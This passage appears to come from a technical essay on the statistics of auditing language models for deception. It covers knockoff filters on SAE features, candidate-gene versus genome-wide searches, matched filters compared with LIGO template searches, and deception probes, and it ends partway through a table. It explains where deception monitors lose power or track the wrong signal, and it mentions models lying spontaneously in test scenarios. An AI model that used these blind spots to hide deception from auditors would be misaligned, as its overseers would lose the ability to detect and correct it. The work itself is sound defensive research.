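*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that tests whether each feature adds information about the label once the values of all the other features are known. The null hypothesis is that it adds none. The method compares each feature with a *knockoff*, a synthetic copy that keeps the feature's correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the label.

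The researcher generates the knockoffs from the features, without using the labels. The knockoffs must be *exchangeable* with the originals, which means that swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. The researcher then fits one model that predicts the label from all the features and knockoffs. Each feature's score, W, is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.

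A feature without extra information is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore indicates how many of the large positive scores are due to chance. The researcher selects the features that score at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies:

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

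If 50 features score above t and four score below −t, for example, the estimated false share is 5/50, or 10%.

Luo and colleagues point out that, because of the 1 in the numerator, the method must select at least ten features or none when q = 0.1, even if several would easily pass a Bonferroni correction. In one of their simulations, where ten of 1,000 variables had real effects, knockoffs found many more of the ten than Benjamini-Hochberg did at q = 0.2, but failed at stricter limits. Luo and colleagues propose a modified version that largely removes this problem. An auditor who uses the original version could miss a deception mechanism that occupies only three or four features, however strong its signal.

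### A knockoff search of SAE features

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applies knockoffs to features from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. It uses 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. The sparse autoencoder had 32,768 features, but the method needs more sentences than features to estimate how the features correlate, so the study kept the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the method selected 129 of these, each with a score of at least 0.158.

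The paper concludes that about 25% of highly active features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. It also suggests researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. But the 10% limit applies to the average share of false discoveries over repeated searches, and the 75% figure doesn't follow from the test.

A feature can miss the threshold because its signal is too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences or because other features already supply its information. The study's scores suggest that it missed some real features. If the knockoffs are valid, features that add no information should have about as many positive scores as negative ones. But 332 of the 512 scores were positive and at most 180 were negative, so a rough lower estimate of the number of informative features is the difference, about 150. If a tenth of the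 129 selected features were false, only about 116 of these informative features would have been found.

Strong overlap between features makes such misses more likely, because each knockoff must then be almost indistinguishable from its original. *Rejoinder* (2019), part of an exchange about knockoffs in genetics, describes a simulation in which standard knockoffs had no power for this reason.

The paper's further evidence that the selected features are real is weaker than it looks. The average score of the selected features was 5.4 times the average size of the other scores, and the paper calls a ratio of 2 to 3 meaningful. But selecting the highest scores creates a gap by itself, and choosing the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2 even if all the scores were normally distributed noise. The paper also describes the features with the most negative scores as misleading, although the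 method assumes that chance alone produces such scores.

The 25% figure covers only the 512 most active features, which are 1.6% of the dictionary. The filter didn't use the sentiment labels, so it doesn't invalidate the test, but it excludes most rarely active features. Rare features can matter, since the third-highest score belonged to a feature active on only 5.2% of the sentences. If a model deceives users only in unusual circumstances, this filter might discard the relevant feature.

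The guarantee depends on an approximation. Knockoffs require the distribution of the features to be known, although the paper states that its method controls false discoveries whatever the underlying distribution. The study approximates the distribution with a multivariate Gaussian (bell curve), but SAE features are far from Gaussian. The feature just mentioned is exactly zero on about 95% of the sentences, whereas a Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero.

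Evidence on how much this matters is mixed:

- *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) simulated features that were either 0 or 1, which resemble SAE features more than a bell curve does. Gaussian knockoffs generally kept the false discovery rate near the target of 0.2.
- *ARK* (2023) simulated features with more extreme values than a Gaussian has. The false discovery rate was slightly too high in the most extreme case and almost always on target in the others.
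- Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2024), in *When knockoffs fail*, found that Gaussian knockoffs exceeded the target when features depended strongly on one another, including in tests with real brain scans and simulated outcomes.

The SAE study's true error rate could therefore be close to 10% or well above it. Blain and colleagues suggest training a classifier to distinguish the original data from the knockoffs. If it succeeds, the knockoffs aren't exchangeable with the original data. A classifier could probably recognise Gaussian knockoffs of SAE features just from their lack of zeros. That would show that the exact guarantee doesn't hold, but not how far the error rate is from 10%. To measure the error rate, a researcher could create labels that depend on a known set of real SAE features and count how many other features the method selects.

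Better knockoffs should be possible for language models. Building knockoffs requires knowing how the features are distributed, and Candès and colleagues list having plenty of unlabelled data as one of several situations in which it is reasonable to assume this knowledge. An auditor can easily collect activations on millions of unlabelled sentences.

Even a valid list of associations doesn't show which features the model uses. Guo and colleagues selected features by applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to measures of association. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of the answer "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across the four models they tested, a probe correctly predicted the direction of such changes in only 17% to 35% of cases.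 Controlling the false discovery rate limits the expected share of false associations, so an auditor who wants to make a causal claim needs a different test.

### Candidate genes and genome-wide searches

Depression genetics is a counterexample to the idea that named hypotheses are more reliable than searches. From the 1990s, researchers tested *candidate genes*, which they chose for their known biology. A favourite was SLC6A4, which affects how cells transport serotonin, a chemical they believed was important in depression. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, they had tested almost 200 genes. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies, covered 26 of these genes and found significant associations for seven.

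These studies were mostly small, with a median sample of 345 people in 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 of how candidate genes interact with the environment. Of the new findings in this literature, 96% were significant, compared with 27% of the attempts to replicate earlier ones. The problem extended beyond depression. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of associations between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 associations studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

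In 2019, psychiatric geneticists retested the best-known genetic hypotheses about depression. They identified 18 genes that at least ten published studies had examined, and for 16 of them found one variant that had received most of the attention. They preregistered their analysis plan. Their data covered 621,214 people, with between 62,138 and 443,264 in each analysis. They used eight measures of depression, including lifetime diagnosis and current severity, and five measures of adversity, such as childhood trauma.

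The cut-off was 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which was deliberately lenient because it corrected for the 16 variants but not for the many measures. One variant, in the gene COMT, passed for current severity (p = 0.002), but each copy lowered the expected severity score by only 1.7%. With more than 120 tests of direct effects, chance would produce about 0.4 results at this cut-off on average. None of the interactions between genes and adversity passed. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were.

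The study retested five of the seven genes with significant meta-analyses, including SLC6A4, and none of their variants passed. Low power can't explain this, since the study had a more than 99.99% chance of detecting direct effects of the size that earlier papers commonly reported. Large studies may measure depression less accurately than small ones, but simulations showed that the study would almost certainly have detected such effects even if half of the diagnoses had been assigned at random.

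Genome-wide association studies take the opposite approach. They test millions of variants without a hypothesis about any of them and use a p-value cut-off of 0.00000005, equivalent to a Bonferroni correction for a million tests. One such study compared 135,458 people with depression and 344,901 without it. Its strongest association had a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, even though the variant changed the odds of depression by only about 4%. Genome-wide studies have now identified dozens to hundreds of locations in the genome associated with depression, according to the review *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*.

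The 2019 retest also compared the 16 candidate variants with the top 16 locations from genome-wide data, which the researchers tested in a separate sample from the UK Biobank, a large health database. Three of the 16 locations were associated with a lifetime diagnosis of depression at the 0.003 cut-off, while none of the candidate variants were. The effects were so small that the median power was only 14%, and the researchers expected between two and seven of the locations to pass.

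The formula for the share of true findings explains this result. Detecting the strongest genome-wide association at the 0.05 level with 80% power would take about 34,100 people. A study of 345 people would have only about 6% power to detect it, barely more than the 5% false positive rate. A significant result would multiply the prior odds by about 1.2, compared with 16 at 80% power, so it would provide almost no evidence. The prior odds were also low, since the favoured genes were no better candidates than other genes.

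A genome-wide search starts with even lower odds for each variant, but its stricter cut-off more than makes up for this. Ioannidis gives the example of 100,000 variants, ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With a 0.05 cut-off and 60% power, only about 0.12% of the significant results would be true. If the researchers instead used the genome-wide cut-off and collected enough data for 80% power, a significant result would multiply a variant's odds of being a true association by 16 million, and more than 99.9% of the significant results would be true.

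Naming a hypothesis therefore helps only if there was a good reason to name it. The candidate genes had plausible biological explanations, but these didn't make an association much more likely. An auditor who tests an SAE feature because someone labelled it "deception" could have a similarly weak reason. A better reason would be that the feature had already passed a corrected search on separate data, or that the same signature had predicted deception in several related models.

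Depression is an especially hard case because it involves many variants with tiny effects. A mechanism in a language model may produce a much larger signal, so a test with a few hundred answers can have high power. But even with high power, most positive results can be false if the prior is low. If only one "deception" label in a hundred were right, a label that tested positive at the 0.05 level with 80% power would have only a 14% chance of being correct.

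## Matched filters: what knowing the form of a signal is worth

So far the auditor has always had directions to score, either a single probe's direction or the 32,768 features of a dictionary. But a fault could shift a model's activations in a direction that no probe or dictionary contains. The amount of data needed to detect the shift then depends on how much the auditor knows about its form. Engineers call the expected form of a signal a *template*, which for activations is usually a direction.

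### The best detector for a known direction

An auditor might average the activations over a set of deceptive answers and subtract the average over a set of honest ones. The result is a vector x with thousands of entries. If deception shifts the activations by a vector μ, then x equals μ plus noise from everything else that differs between the answers, such as topic and wording. The noise's covariance matrix, Σ, describes how noisy each entry of x is and which entries vary together.

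A linear detector multiplies each entry of x by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the vector of weights, the shift contributes wᵀμ to the score on average, and the noise gives the score a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The squared signal-to-noise ratio is therefore:

(wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The best weights follow from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths. Since wᵀμ is the inner product of Σ^(1/2)w and Σ^(−1/2)μ, the inequality gives:

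(wᵀμ)² ≤ (wᵀΣw) × (μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)

Dividing both sides by wᵀΣw shows that no linear detector can have a squared signal-to-noise ratio above μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. A detector reaches this limit when the two vectors are parallel, meaning its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. The signal-to-noise ratio of this detector, called the *matched filter*, is √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ), which is the effect size in standard errors that determined the power of the earlier tests.

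If the noise is Gaussian, nonlinear detectors can't do better than the matched filter. Panther, Moncrieff and Button (2026) explain in *Weak in the Presence of Beauty*, a review of gravitational-wave astronomy, that the filter's output is then equivalent to the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are with the signal and without it. For a given false positive rate, no test of a fully known signal has more power than one based on this ratio.

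The weights depend on the noise as well as the signal. Suppose deception shifts two entries by one unit each, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first entry and 3 in the second. The matched filter gives the second entry one-ninth the weight of the first and achieves a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.05. Weighting the entries equally gives a ratio of 0.63, so the auditor would need 2.8 times as much data to reach the same power.

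An entry without signal can also help. Suppose the shift affects only the first of two entries, and their noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The first entry alone gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. The matched filter subtracts 0.9 times the second entry, which removes most of the shared noise and raises the ratio to 2.3.

### The energy test for an unknown direction

An auditor who doesn't know the direction of a shift can still test whether the activations have moved at all. The simplest method is an *energy test*. The auditor whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, and then sums the squares of the entries. This sum, xᵀΣ⁻¹x, tends to increase whichever way the activations shift.

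But every entry adds noise to the total, including the many that contain almost no signal. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, noise alone produces an average total of 4,096 with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90.5. The cut-off for a 5% false positive rate is about 4,246. A shift of s standard errors adds s² to the average total. To pass the cut-off 80% of the time, it must add about 230, which requires a shift of about 15.2 standard errors.

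The next table compares this case with the two earlier ones. All three tests have a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, and the last column assumes a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations along the direction of the shift.

| What the auditor knows about the direction | Effect needed in standard errors | Relative data needed | Answers of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact direction | 2.49 | 1 | 77 |
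| It is one of 32,768 listed directions | 5.51 | 4.9 | 379 |
| Nothing | 15.2 | 37 | about 2,880 |

Having a list thus saves more data than narrowing it to one entry. Going from no knowledge to a list of 32,768 directions cuts the data an auditor needs by a factor of 7.6, and learning which direction is the right one cuts it by a further factor of 4.9.

The energy test amounts to a search over every possible direction. x scores highest along its own direction, where the score is the length of x, the square root of the energy. Noise alone makes this top score about 64 standard errors, whereas the top score among 32,768 independent noise features is about 4.1. A real shift of 15.2 standard errors raises the length only to about 65.8, because the shift is nearly perpendicular to the noise and the squares of perpendicular lengths add.

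The data requirement also grows faster with the number of dimensions than it does with the length of a list. The energy a shift must add is proportional to the standard deviation of the total, which grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. A layer four times as wide therefore needs about twice the data, while a list four times as long needs only about 10% more.

A positive energy test also gives only a rough idea of the shift's direction. When the shift is just large enough to detect reliably, the observed vector x is typically about 77 degrees from the true shift.

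An auditor who doesn't know the exact direction of the shift can still avoid most of the 37-fold increase in required data by ruling out most of the 4,096 dimensions. If the auditor knows that the shift lies within a particular set of ten dimensions, an energy test restricted to those dimensions needs an effect of 4.0 standard errors, or 2.6 times the data of a test with the exact direction. With 100 dimensions, it needs 6.4 standard errors and 6.6 times the data.

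### What a wrong template costs

A matched filter has an advantage only if its template is close to the true shift. After whitening, the template is a unit vector, and its score measures only the part of the shift along that vector. If the shift is s standard errors long and lies at an angle θ to the template, the average score is s × cos θ. Matching the average score of a perfectly aligned template therefore takes 1/cos² θ times as much data.

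| Cosine of the angle | Data relative to a perfect template | Power with 77 answers of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 72% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 54% |
| 0.45 | 4.9 | 30% |
| 0.16 | 39 | 11% |
| 0 | No amount is enough | 5% |

A small error in the template adds little to the amount of data needed. If the cosine between the template and the true signal is 0.9, they are 26 degrees apart, but the auditor needs only about a quarter more data than with a perfect template.

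When the single template's cosine with the true direction is below about 0.45, searching the 32,768 listed directions takes less data than testing that template, provided that the list contains the true direction. If the closest entry in the list is also off, the list search has the same kind of loss. The energy test beats the list search when the closest entry's cosine is below about 0.36, and beats the single template when the template's cosine is below about 0.16.

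A matched filter cannot detect a shift perpendicular to its template. The test reports a detection only at its false positive rate of 5%, however many answers the auditor collects. A guessed template in 4,096 dimensions is usually nearly perpendicular to the shift, because the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64.

The cosine can also be negative, and then deception lowers the score. This happened on one of the datasets that Natarajan and colleagues used to test their baseline probe. A one-sided test with such a template becomes less likely to detect the shift as the auditor collects more data.

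The relevant angle is the one measured after whitening. In the example with noise of 1 and 3, the auditor who weighted the two entries equally had the direction of the shift exactly right but ignored the noise. This reduced the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.05 to 0.63, the same loss as from a template with a cosine of 0.6. Two directions that are similar in the raw activations can therefore perform very differently as detectors.

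An auditor who doubts the template can run the matched filter and the energy test together, each at the 0.025 level, which keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 5%. To keep 80% power, the matched filter then needs 27% more data than it would alone, and the energy test needs 13% more. For the matched filter, this is a modest increase in exchange for some protection against a wrong template, but the energy test will still detect only a large shift unless the auditor has a lot of data.

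### Gravitational-wave searches with and without templates

Astronomers have compared the two approaches on the same data for more than a decade. Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime that slightly change the distances between objects. The LIGO observatory has detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, and each measures tiny differences between the lengths of its two 4-kilometre arms. General relativity predicts the signal from two black holes that spiral together and merge. The signal's frequency and amplitude rise until the merger, and its exact form depends mainly on the black holes' masses and spins.

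Panther and colleagues describe the targets of a template search as "known unknowns" because astronomers know what kind of source they are looking for but not its masses or spins, so they compare the data with a large bank of templates. This is more like searching through a list of directions than testing a single one.

A generic search uses an energy test instead of templates. It divides the data into small cells of time and frequency, finds clusters of cells with more power than the noise usually has, and checks whether both detectors recorded the same waveform.

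LIGO's first detection, GW150914, came on September 14, 2015. A generic search reported it within three minutes, and template searches confirmed it afterwards. Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, give the rate at which noise alone would produce an equally strong event in each search:

| Search | False alarm rate | Significance |
|---|---|---|
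| About 250,000 templates | Less than 1 in 203,000 years | Above 5.1σ |
| Generic, signals with rising frequency | Less than 1 in 22,500 years | Above 4.6σ |
| Generic, no assumption about how the frequency changes | 1 in 8,400 years | 4.4σ |

The physicists estimated these rates by shifting one detector's data in time by much more than ten milliseconds, the longest a gravitational wave can take to travel between the sites. Any event that then appears in both detectors must be a coincidence. By repeating this with different shifts, they turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of 608,000 years of noise for the template search and 67,400 years for the generic one.

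The gap between 5.1σ and 4.6σ reflects how much noise the physicists simulated for each search, not the value of templates. GW150914 was strong enough to detect easily with or without templates. Both figures are lower limits, because it was stronger than every noise event in its category. The physicists divided each length of simulated noise by three to correct for searching three categories of signal, which gave 203,000 years for the search with templates and 22,500 years for the search without them.

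The fall from 4.6σ to 4.4σ is more informative because it shows the effect of dropping one assumption about the signal's form. Without the requirement that the frequency rise, four noise events were stronger than GW150914. *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) traces all four to chance combinations of brief disturbances called blip glitches. Events with a rising frequency were almost ten times rarer in the noise than other events that passed the filters for known glitches, so even a rough description of the signal removed most of the false alarms.

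Templates mattered much more for the second detection, GW151226, in December 2015. Its peak amplitude was about a third of GW150914's, and its energy was spread over about 55 cycles in one second, whereas GW150914's frequency and amplitude rose to their peak over about eight cycles in a fifth of a second. A template adds up a long, weak signal cycle by cycle, while an energy test has to include more cells, and therefore more noise, to capture it.

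*GW151226* (Abbott et al., 2016) reports that a template search running on live data identified the signal within 70 seconds, so generic searches aren't inherently faster. The generic searches that had found GW150914 missed this signal. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) gives its significance in the two full template analyses as 5.3σ and 4.5σ. *Understanding the LIGO GW150914 event* (2016) describes a similar result from outside researchers, whose own template-free method confirmed GW150914 but found no significant sign of GW151226. They concluded that templates were essential in that case.

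*GWTC-5.0* (2026), the latest catalogue of detections, lists 161 new candidates from April 2024 to January 2025, each more likely to be real than noise according to at least one search. Three template searches found 100, 121 and 126 of them. The search without templates found 64, only four of which no other search found.

The volume of space a search covers grows with the cube of its sensitivity, so finding 64 mergers instead of 100 to 126 suggests that the search without templates needed signals roughly 16% to 25% stronger. For an auditor, making up that loss would take about 1.3 to 1.6 times as much data, far less than the 37-fold increase for the energy test in 4,096 dimensions.

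The estimate is crude, partly because the search without templates was not fully generic. It used a machine-learning classifier and other filters designed to favour black hole mergers, which narrows the gap. It also excluded signals that only one detector recorded, which widens it. Some of the 161 candidates are probably noise.

However, the loss is modest here because mergers of heavy black holes are short and cover a narrow range of frequencies, so they occupy few cells and the search adds up little noise. Abbott, Abbott and colleagues note that generic searches approach the sensitivity of matched filters for such signals. The restricted energy tests above show the same pattern, needing 2.6 times the data in ten dimensions and 37 times in 4,096.

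### GW190521, a signal that one template bank covered poorly

The generic search sometimes does best. GW190521, a signal from May 2019, came from two black holes with a combined mass about 150 times the Sun's. It lasted a tenth of a second, with about four cycles in the range the detectors could measure. *GW190521* (Abbott et al., 2020) reports how three searches rated the signal and how well they recovered thousands of similar simulated signals added to real detector data.

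| Search | False alarm rate for GW190521 | Simulated signals recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 1 in 4,900 years | 36% |
| Templates (GstLAL) | 1 in 829 years | 45% |
| Templates (PyCBC) | 1 in 0.94 years | 11% |

A simulated signal counted as recovered if its false alarm rate was below 1 in 4,900 years. PyCBC's result alone would have been unremarkable, since noise produces an event that strong about once a year.

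The paper attributes this partly to PyCBC having few templates for black holes this heavy. PyCBC's best template gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 12.6, compared with 14.7 for GstLAL. If template mismatch explained the whole difference, it would correspond to a cosine of about 0.86. A loss of that size shouldn't hide a strong signal. But glitches resemble the short templates for heavy black holes, so some of these templates produce many more false alarms than others.

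The generic search rated GW190521 as more significant than GstLAL did, but GstLAL recovered more of the simulated signals. In 7.8% of the simulations, the generic search gave a false-alarm rate below 1 in 4,900 years while GstLAL gave one above 1 in 829 years, so the generic search's advantage on the real signal was partly luck. For signals of this kind, searching with a good set of templates worked slightly better than searching with none, and searching with a sparse set worked much worse.

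All the templates were simplified too, leaving out effects such as precession, in which the plane of the orbit wobbles. The data slightly favoured a precessing orbit. A companion paper on the catalogue's methods, also titled *GWTC-5.0* (2026), says template searches could still detect GW190521 because it differed only slightly from the simplified templates. It adds that searches lose sensitivity where the missing effects are large, and that templates with more complete physics have found additional marginal candidates.

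The collaborations run both kinds of search because the generic one covers some of these gaps. The paper on GW190521 suggests multiplying the generic search's false alarm rate by three to account for the three analyses. That gives about 1 in 1,600 years, which is still significant, so adding a generic search to the template searches did little to weaken the detection.

So far, though, the generic searches have not revealed a new kind of source. Every highly significant candidate is consistent with a merger of black holes or neutron stars. *All-sky search for short gravitational-wave bursts* (2025) applied four generic methods to eight months of data and found nothing significant beyond the black hole mergers that other searches had already identified. The templates have performed well partly because theory had predicted the sources that turned out to be detectable, and an auditor can't assume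 the same of a model's faults.

### Where the comparison with activations weakens

A matched filter is the best possible test only if the noise is Gaussian and the auditor knows its covariance. LIGO's noise isn't Gaussian, and it changes over time. Panther and colleagues list laser fluctuations, lightning and animals among the causes of glitches, which produce many more high scores than Gaussian noise would. Activations aren't Gaussian either. One example is the SAE feature that was exactly zero on about 95% of sentences. Their noise also depends on the kind of prompt, so a covariance measured on trivia questions may be wrong for conversations about finance.

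The energy test is much more sensitive to such errors than the matched filter. If the true noise variance is 5% higher than the auditor's estimate in every direction, the expected total energy in 4,096 dimensions rises by about 205. The cut-off was only 150 above the original expected total, so the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 72%. The matched filter's false positive rate rises only to 5.4%. Knowing the form of the signal therefore also protects the auditor against errors about the noise, which the table of data requirements doesn't show.

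The covariance is hard to estimate. In 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 200 answers has no inverse, so the auditor can't use it to calculate Σ⁻¹μ. They can instead make simplifying assumptions about the noise or measure it on a much larger set of unlabelled text, but the second option helps only if that text resembles the answers in the test.

As a precaution, LIGO's searches measure the noise spectrum from the data and repeat the measurement at regular intervals. An auditor can similarly re-estimate the covariance for each kind of prompt.

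LIGO's template searches also check whether high-scoring data match the template's shape, because a loud enough glitch can score highly against a template it barely resembles. The search for GW150914 compared the data with the template in several frequency bands and calculated a mismatch statistic, which is close to 1 for a real signal. Values above 1 reduced the score, so a mismatch of 4 would turn a score of 10 into 5.6. An auditor could likewise check whether a high deception score comes from the whole activation pattern the template predicts or from a few extreme entries.

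Shuffling the "honest" and "deceptive" labels serves the same purpose as shifting LIGO's data in time and has the same weakness. A disturbance that hit both detectors at once would no longer line up in the shifted data, so the simulated noise would not account for it. The physicists had to rule out such disturbances separately with seismometers, magnetometers and other sensors at each site. Shuffling the labels would break the link between role-play and false answers in the data from von Klinski and colleagues, so a probe that detected only role-play would pass the test.

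Auditors can also copy the use of simulated signals by adding a known shift to the activations of honest answers and counting how often the test detects it. This measures the test's power under real noise, without any assumption about the noise's distribution, but only for the shift the auditor chose. If a model's deception moves the activations in a different direction, the test may have far less power than it had for the simulated shift.

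The most important difference is that physicists could calculate the template for a black hole merger before anyone had observed one, and the first detection matched the prediction. No comparable theory predicts which direction in a language model's activations will represent deception, so an auditor has to estimate it from examples of deceptive answers. The angle between the estimated direction and the true shift therefore depends on how many examples there are and whether they involve the same kind of deception as the model under test.

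## Deception probes as learned templates

Auditors usually make that estimate with a deception probe. The probe learns a direction from examples, and the auditor can then apply that direction as a template to new answers.

### How an auditor builds a probe

The auditor starts with two sets of answers that differ in deception and in as little else as possible. The probe from Natarajan and colleagues uses instruction pairs, which put the same factual statement after an honest instruction and after a deceptive one. Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt several alternatives from earlier work, including probes trained on true and false statements, on stories in which a character has a reason to lie, and on truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt. One of the smallest uses a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answers "yes" and "no".

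The auditor runs every example through the model and records the activations at one layer. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which a probe did best on held-out training examples, which was usually near the middle of the network. For the instruction-pair probe, this rule gave layer 4, presumably because the two instructions are easy to tell apart at almost any layer. A contrast this easy gives little guidance about where the model represents deception. The researchers instead used layer 22, which did better on a separate set of role-play lies.

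An answer has one activation vector per token, so the auditor also needs a rule for combining the tokens' scores. Averaging works well when the signal runs through the whole answer, because the noise in different tokens partly cancels. Taking the highest score can catch a lie that takes up only a few words of a long transcript, but it also picks up the largest noise score, which grows with the transcript's length.

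The last step is to calculate the weights. The simplest method subtracts the average activation for honest answers from the average for deceptive ones. Logistic regression instead adjusts the weights until the score predicts the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.

### From the probe to the matched filter

A third method, *linear discriminant analysis*, gives the matched filter directly. It estimates the shift μ by the difference between the two averages, m_D − m_H, and the noise covariance Σ by the variation within each group. The weights are:

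ŵ = Σ̂⁻¹(m_D − m_H)

This is the matched filter's Σ⁻¹μ with estimates in place of the true values. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that no score has a higher AUROC than the version with the true values if both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves that logistic regression finds the same direction under these conditions, given unlimited data. The plain difference of means leaves out Σ̂⁻¹, so it matches the other two only when the noise is the same in every direction.

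With limited data, the estimates introduce errors. Suppose the auditor has n answers of each kind and knows the noise covariance. After whitening, each entry of m_D − m_H has an error with a variance of 2/n. Over p dimensions, these errors add about 2p/n to the squared length of the template. If the true averages are Δ standard deviations apart, the cosine between the learned template and the true shift is about:

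Δ / √(Δ² + 2p/n)

Δ is 2.3 for a shift that would give an AUROC of 0.95 with a perfect template. With 100 answers of each kind in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is 0.25, and the AUROC on new answers falls to 0.66. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 would take about 6,500 answers of each kind. If the auditor could confine the probe to 100 dimensions that contain the shift, about 160 of each kind would be enough.

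Estimating the covariance from the same answers adds more error. *Discriminant analysis in small and large dimensions* (2017) derives the distribution of the resulting score. With N answers, the variance of the score's noise grows by a factor of about 1 + (p − 1)/(N − p), which becomes very large as N falls towards p. The next table combines the two errors for a probe in 100 dimensions whose best possible AUROC is 0.95.

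| Training answers of each kind | AUROC with the noise known | AUROC with the noise estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Most probes have far more dimensions than training answers. Many directions then separate the training set perfectly, and the penalty on large weights determines which one the auditor gets. The equivalent step in discriminant analysis is to add a constant to the diagonal of Σ̂. This treats the noise as more uniform than it looks and moves the weights towards the plain difference of means.

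The problem is easier with real activations than it would be with 4,096 equally important dimensions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B's activations on the true and false statements they tested effectively varied in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. They also compared all three ways of calculating the weights and chose logistic regression because its probes transferred best between kinds of statement.

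### The 2,000 probes of Natarajan and colleagues

Current work on deception probes starts from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who trained instruction-pair probes on simple facts and tested them on lies with a purpose. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) explains that models were instructed to be honest or deceptive in the training examples, but deceived spontaneously in the test scenarios, for instance about insider trading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. The probes also sometimes flagged completely honest answers.

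To find out which choices in the recipe matter, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pairs, training facts, token rules and layers. They then measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor accounted for. A second run on Llama 3.3 70B gave similar results.

| Source of variation | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
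| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token rule | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The wording of the two instructions therefore determined most of a probe's performance. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes learn an intention to deceive, regardless of what the facts are about. But the percentages depend on the range of options tested, and on Gemma the researchers tried only layers 20, 25 and 31. The choice of layer can matter much more than these results suggest. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on lies about whether the model knew the answer to a hazardous question. The AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

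Natarajan and colleagues then wrote 57 new instruction pairs, including one for each of the 16 types of deception, and picked the pair whose probe did best on 150 separate validation answers. This probe averaged an AUROC of 0.721 over the ten test datasets. The default pair from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored only slightly lower, at 0.689, while choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset gave a much higher 0.797.

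The researchers made that last choice after seeing the scores, which inflates the 0.797 somewhat. More importantly, an auditor who doesn't know how a model deceives can't choose the right probe this way.

Two further checks address these problems. The first used a newly generated dataset for each of the 16 types, which made the matching probe a specific hypothesis to test. The matching probe ranked in the top three for eight types, compared with three expected by chance, and beat the default probe on 12 of the 16. But many probes scored highly on some types, such as evasion and hoaxes, so they partly share a general signal.

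In the second check, the split-half test, the winning probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. It came in the top three in 67%, so the differences between probes are mostly real. But both halves contain the same kind of deception in the same scenarios, so the test doesn't show how well the probes would detect a kind the auditor has never seen.

Knowing the type of deception therefore helps, but less than the 0.797 suggests. The specialised probes also scored well below what linear probes can achieve. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each test dataset, nine of the ten reached at least 0.993 on the rest of that dataset. The activations contain a nearly perfect linear signal for almost every kind of deception tested, and the difficulty is finding the right template without examples of that kind.

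### What probes learn instead of deception

Templates sometimes fail because the honest and deceptive training examples differ in something besides honesty. With instruction pairs, that could be whether the answer fits the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues describe a model playing a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two fatal crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because telling the truth went against the role. A probe for overt lies scored it correctly.

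Von Klinski and colleagues tested this explanation with simple questions that came with a formatting rule. If the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, "(13)" is correct but breaks the rule, while "[11]" follows the rule but is wrong. A probe that tracks truth should still rank the correct answers higher. The table gives AUROCs on this test and on the role-play data, where the true and false answers followed either different prompts or the same one.

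| What the probe learned from | Role-play, different prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
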